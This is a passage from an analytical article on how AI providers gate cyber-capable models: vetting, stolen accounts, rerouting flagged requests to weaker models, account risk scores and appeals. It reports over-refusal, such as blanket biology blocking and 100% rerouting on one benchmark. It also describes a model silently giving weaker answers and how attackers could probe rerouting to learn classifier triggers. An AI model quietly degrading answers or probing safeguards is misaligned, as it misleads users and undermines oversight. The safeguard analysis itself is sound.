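The company aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a faster case in which Claude blocked a researcher's work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon. Fast decisions help honest applicants but leave little time to check more than identity and paperwork. Certifications show that applicants have skill and a career to lose, but that skill can also make misuse more damaging.

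A provider can avoid some of this vetting by restricting what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when people can prompt the model directly. The company therefore lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos through a product that returns only findings and suggested patches, so an attacker with access to the product could not ask it to write an exploit.

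### Stolen and shared accounts

A provider vets a person, but a thief may later use that person's account. Suppose vetted researchers send 1 harmful query in 2 million, as in the example, but thieves control 1 vetted account in 10,000 and a tenth of their queries are harmful. If stolen accounts are as active as others, the prior for vetted accounts rises to about 1 in 100,000, the same as for ordinary ones. Stricter background checks would hardly lower it, because nearly all the risk comes from theft.

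Providers ask vetted users for strong account security. Since September 1, 2026, individuals in OpenAI's cyber programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to standard access. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys, the credentials that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access and require logins that resist phishing. Organisations at the higher tiers also need company-controlled devices and background checks on staff.

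Seat limits discourage organisations from sharing access. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose vetted access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI's contract instead requires most organisations to cover third parties' claims, without a cap, if anyone misuses their approved credentials. That gives a company a strong reason to watch its own staff, but it won't deter someone who steals the credentials.

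### Businesses with many end users

Thousands of unrelated people may send queries through one company's account, so a single risk score for that account reflects only their average behavior. Banning the account over one attacker cuts off everyone else who uses it, but leaving it open lets the attacker hide among its legitimate users.

OpenAI lets these customers attach a safety identifier to their traffic so that OpenAI can act against one end user. This works only if the customer supplies the identifiers and knows its users well enough to stop a banned one from signing up again. The analyst Litan pointed out in IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's ID check at the time verified the organisation and not its individual users.

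Anthropic is stricter about letting approved organisations pass vetted capabilities on to clients. Its approval normally covers only an organisation's own security work, and a firm needs separate approval for each service it offers clients. The firm's staff may use Claude and deliver the finished work, or the firm may build a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt freely.

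People who use Claude through another company's software also depend on that company's arrangements for vetted access. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a user asked how to apply to the program and learned that only Enterprise teams could.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A provider can also handle a flagged request without refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, if classifiers flagged them as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic told users whenever this happened.

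An answer from a weaker model harms an honest user less than a refusal does, so the provider can reroute a query on weaker evidence than it would need to refuse it. If the only choices are answering and refusing, the provider should refuse when the odds of harm exceed A/M, the loss from a wrongful refusal divided by the loss from a missed attack. With the losses used above, this is 1 to 100. If rerouting an honest user causes a tenth of the loss of a refusal, and the weaker model is useless to the attacker, the odds needed to justify rerouting fall to 1 to 1,000.

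The weaker model must be unable to help with an attack, and it needs its own checks. If Opus also blocks the rerouted request, Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again, or applying for vetted access if the work is defensive.

Anthropic used the lower cost to screen very broadly. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. After the update, questions about lab results and symptoms mostly reached Fable, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*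 (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before.

### Error rates and complaints

At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved any rerouting. This figure includes correct flags, so it is not a false positive rate, but at realistic base rates nearly all the affected users were probably harmless. A rate of 5% is 50,000 sessions per million, while Anthropic's probe cascade refuses about 500 exchanges per million. The figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many exchanges, but few users would tolerate outright refusals in 5% of sessions.

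The average also doesn't show how unevenly the burden falls. Security researchers complained that Fable's filters blocked tasks as simple as analysing code, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The rerouting rate was 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test.

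Anthropic later withdrew the model for 19 days under an export-control order, then restored it with an additional classifier. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, links the order to a researcher who had got Fable to find and demonstrate a real software flaw. After the model's return, 69% of the blogger's coding requests went to Opus 4.8, as did 9 of 12 in another tester's sample. Anthropic had warned that some routine coding and debugging would be affected. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a programmer's experience can be very far from the average.

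Complaints also led Anthropic to reroute queries more openly. Fable 5 at first gave weaker answers to certain developer queries without notice, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites press reports. Within two days Anthropic said it had made the "wrong tradeoff" and switched to visible rerouting. Business customers' software now receives a refusal code when a classifier blocks a request, and developers can set up a weaker model to answer instead. Users of the Opus models can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged message pauses the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

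Attackers can learn from visible rerouting which wordings trigger the classifier. But silent weakening leaves honest users relying on an answer they wrongly believe is the model's best, which is worse for someone fixing a security flaw or comparing models. Anthropic's switch to visible rerouting therefore seems right.

### What providers publish about account scores

Providers publish much more about their checks on queries than about their account scores. For example, OpenAI reports that in a SecureBio test of biology requests, Astra and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, which means they refused harmless requests nearly five times as often.

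OpenAI's system card for Astra does not give comparable figures for account ratings, such as the number of accounts rated as higher risk, the share of them that go on to misuse the model, or the share of attackers whose accounts had a normal rating. Few providers publish such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether account scores identify attackers or mostly flag specialists.

Figures on how well risk scores work can mislead, because an account under stricter rules is refused answers that other accounts get, and its later record can then seem to confirm its rating. The TSA's arrest figures had a similar flaw. A blind test would avoid it here too, by having reviewers judge conversations from a random sample of accounts at every score level without seeing the scores.

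AI providers are better placed than airports to run such a test. They keep logs and probably see far more attempted misuse than airports see attempted attacks. They could publish the results as broad averages, which would tell attackers little about how to get a low score.

### Privacy and appeals

To score accounts, a provider has to keep conversations and link them. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic decided to keep all traffic, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. It promised to log all staff access to the data, not to train models on it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Some evaluators still withheld their private test questions from Fable 5.

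Anthropic has since developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which run automated monitoring on the customer's own cloud (TechRadar, *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*). The system was not yet generally available in October. Members of the Cyber Verification Program must also accept data retention unless their organisation has an exemption. A lone security researcher gives up more privacy than an ordinary user, because Anthropic also asks for a photo ID and possibly a selfie.

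Keeping less data can make decisions harder to explain. OpenAI has promised some customers that it will not retain their data, so it cannot always give a detailed reason when the system that monitors the model for misbehaviour pauses a conversation.

Applicants for vetted access have limited ways to challenge a rejection. OpenAI says on its help site that nobody can manually override a verification result or provide more details about it, and that only some verification processes offer a retry or an appeal. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the ID check but still getting a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. The researcher also reports that Anthropic had approved them instantly. This is one person's account,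 but it fits OpenAI's stated policy.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants at both companies keep ordinary access.

Reapplying can fix a missing document, but it does not help an ordinary user whose risk rating is wrong. That user may notice only that the model refuses more often. OpenAI's prompt to apply for vetted access helps some of these users, but not those who lack the right documents or a professional reason. A provider could instead tell users that their account is under stricter rules and let them request human review. Attackers would learn their rating too, so the provider should not reveal which queries led to it. Human review costs money, but each successful appeal would give the provider a confirmed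 false positive to use in measuring and correcting its scores.
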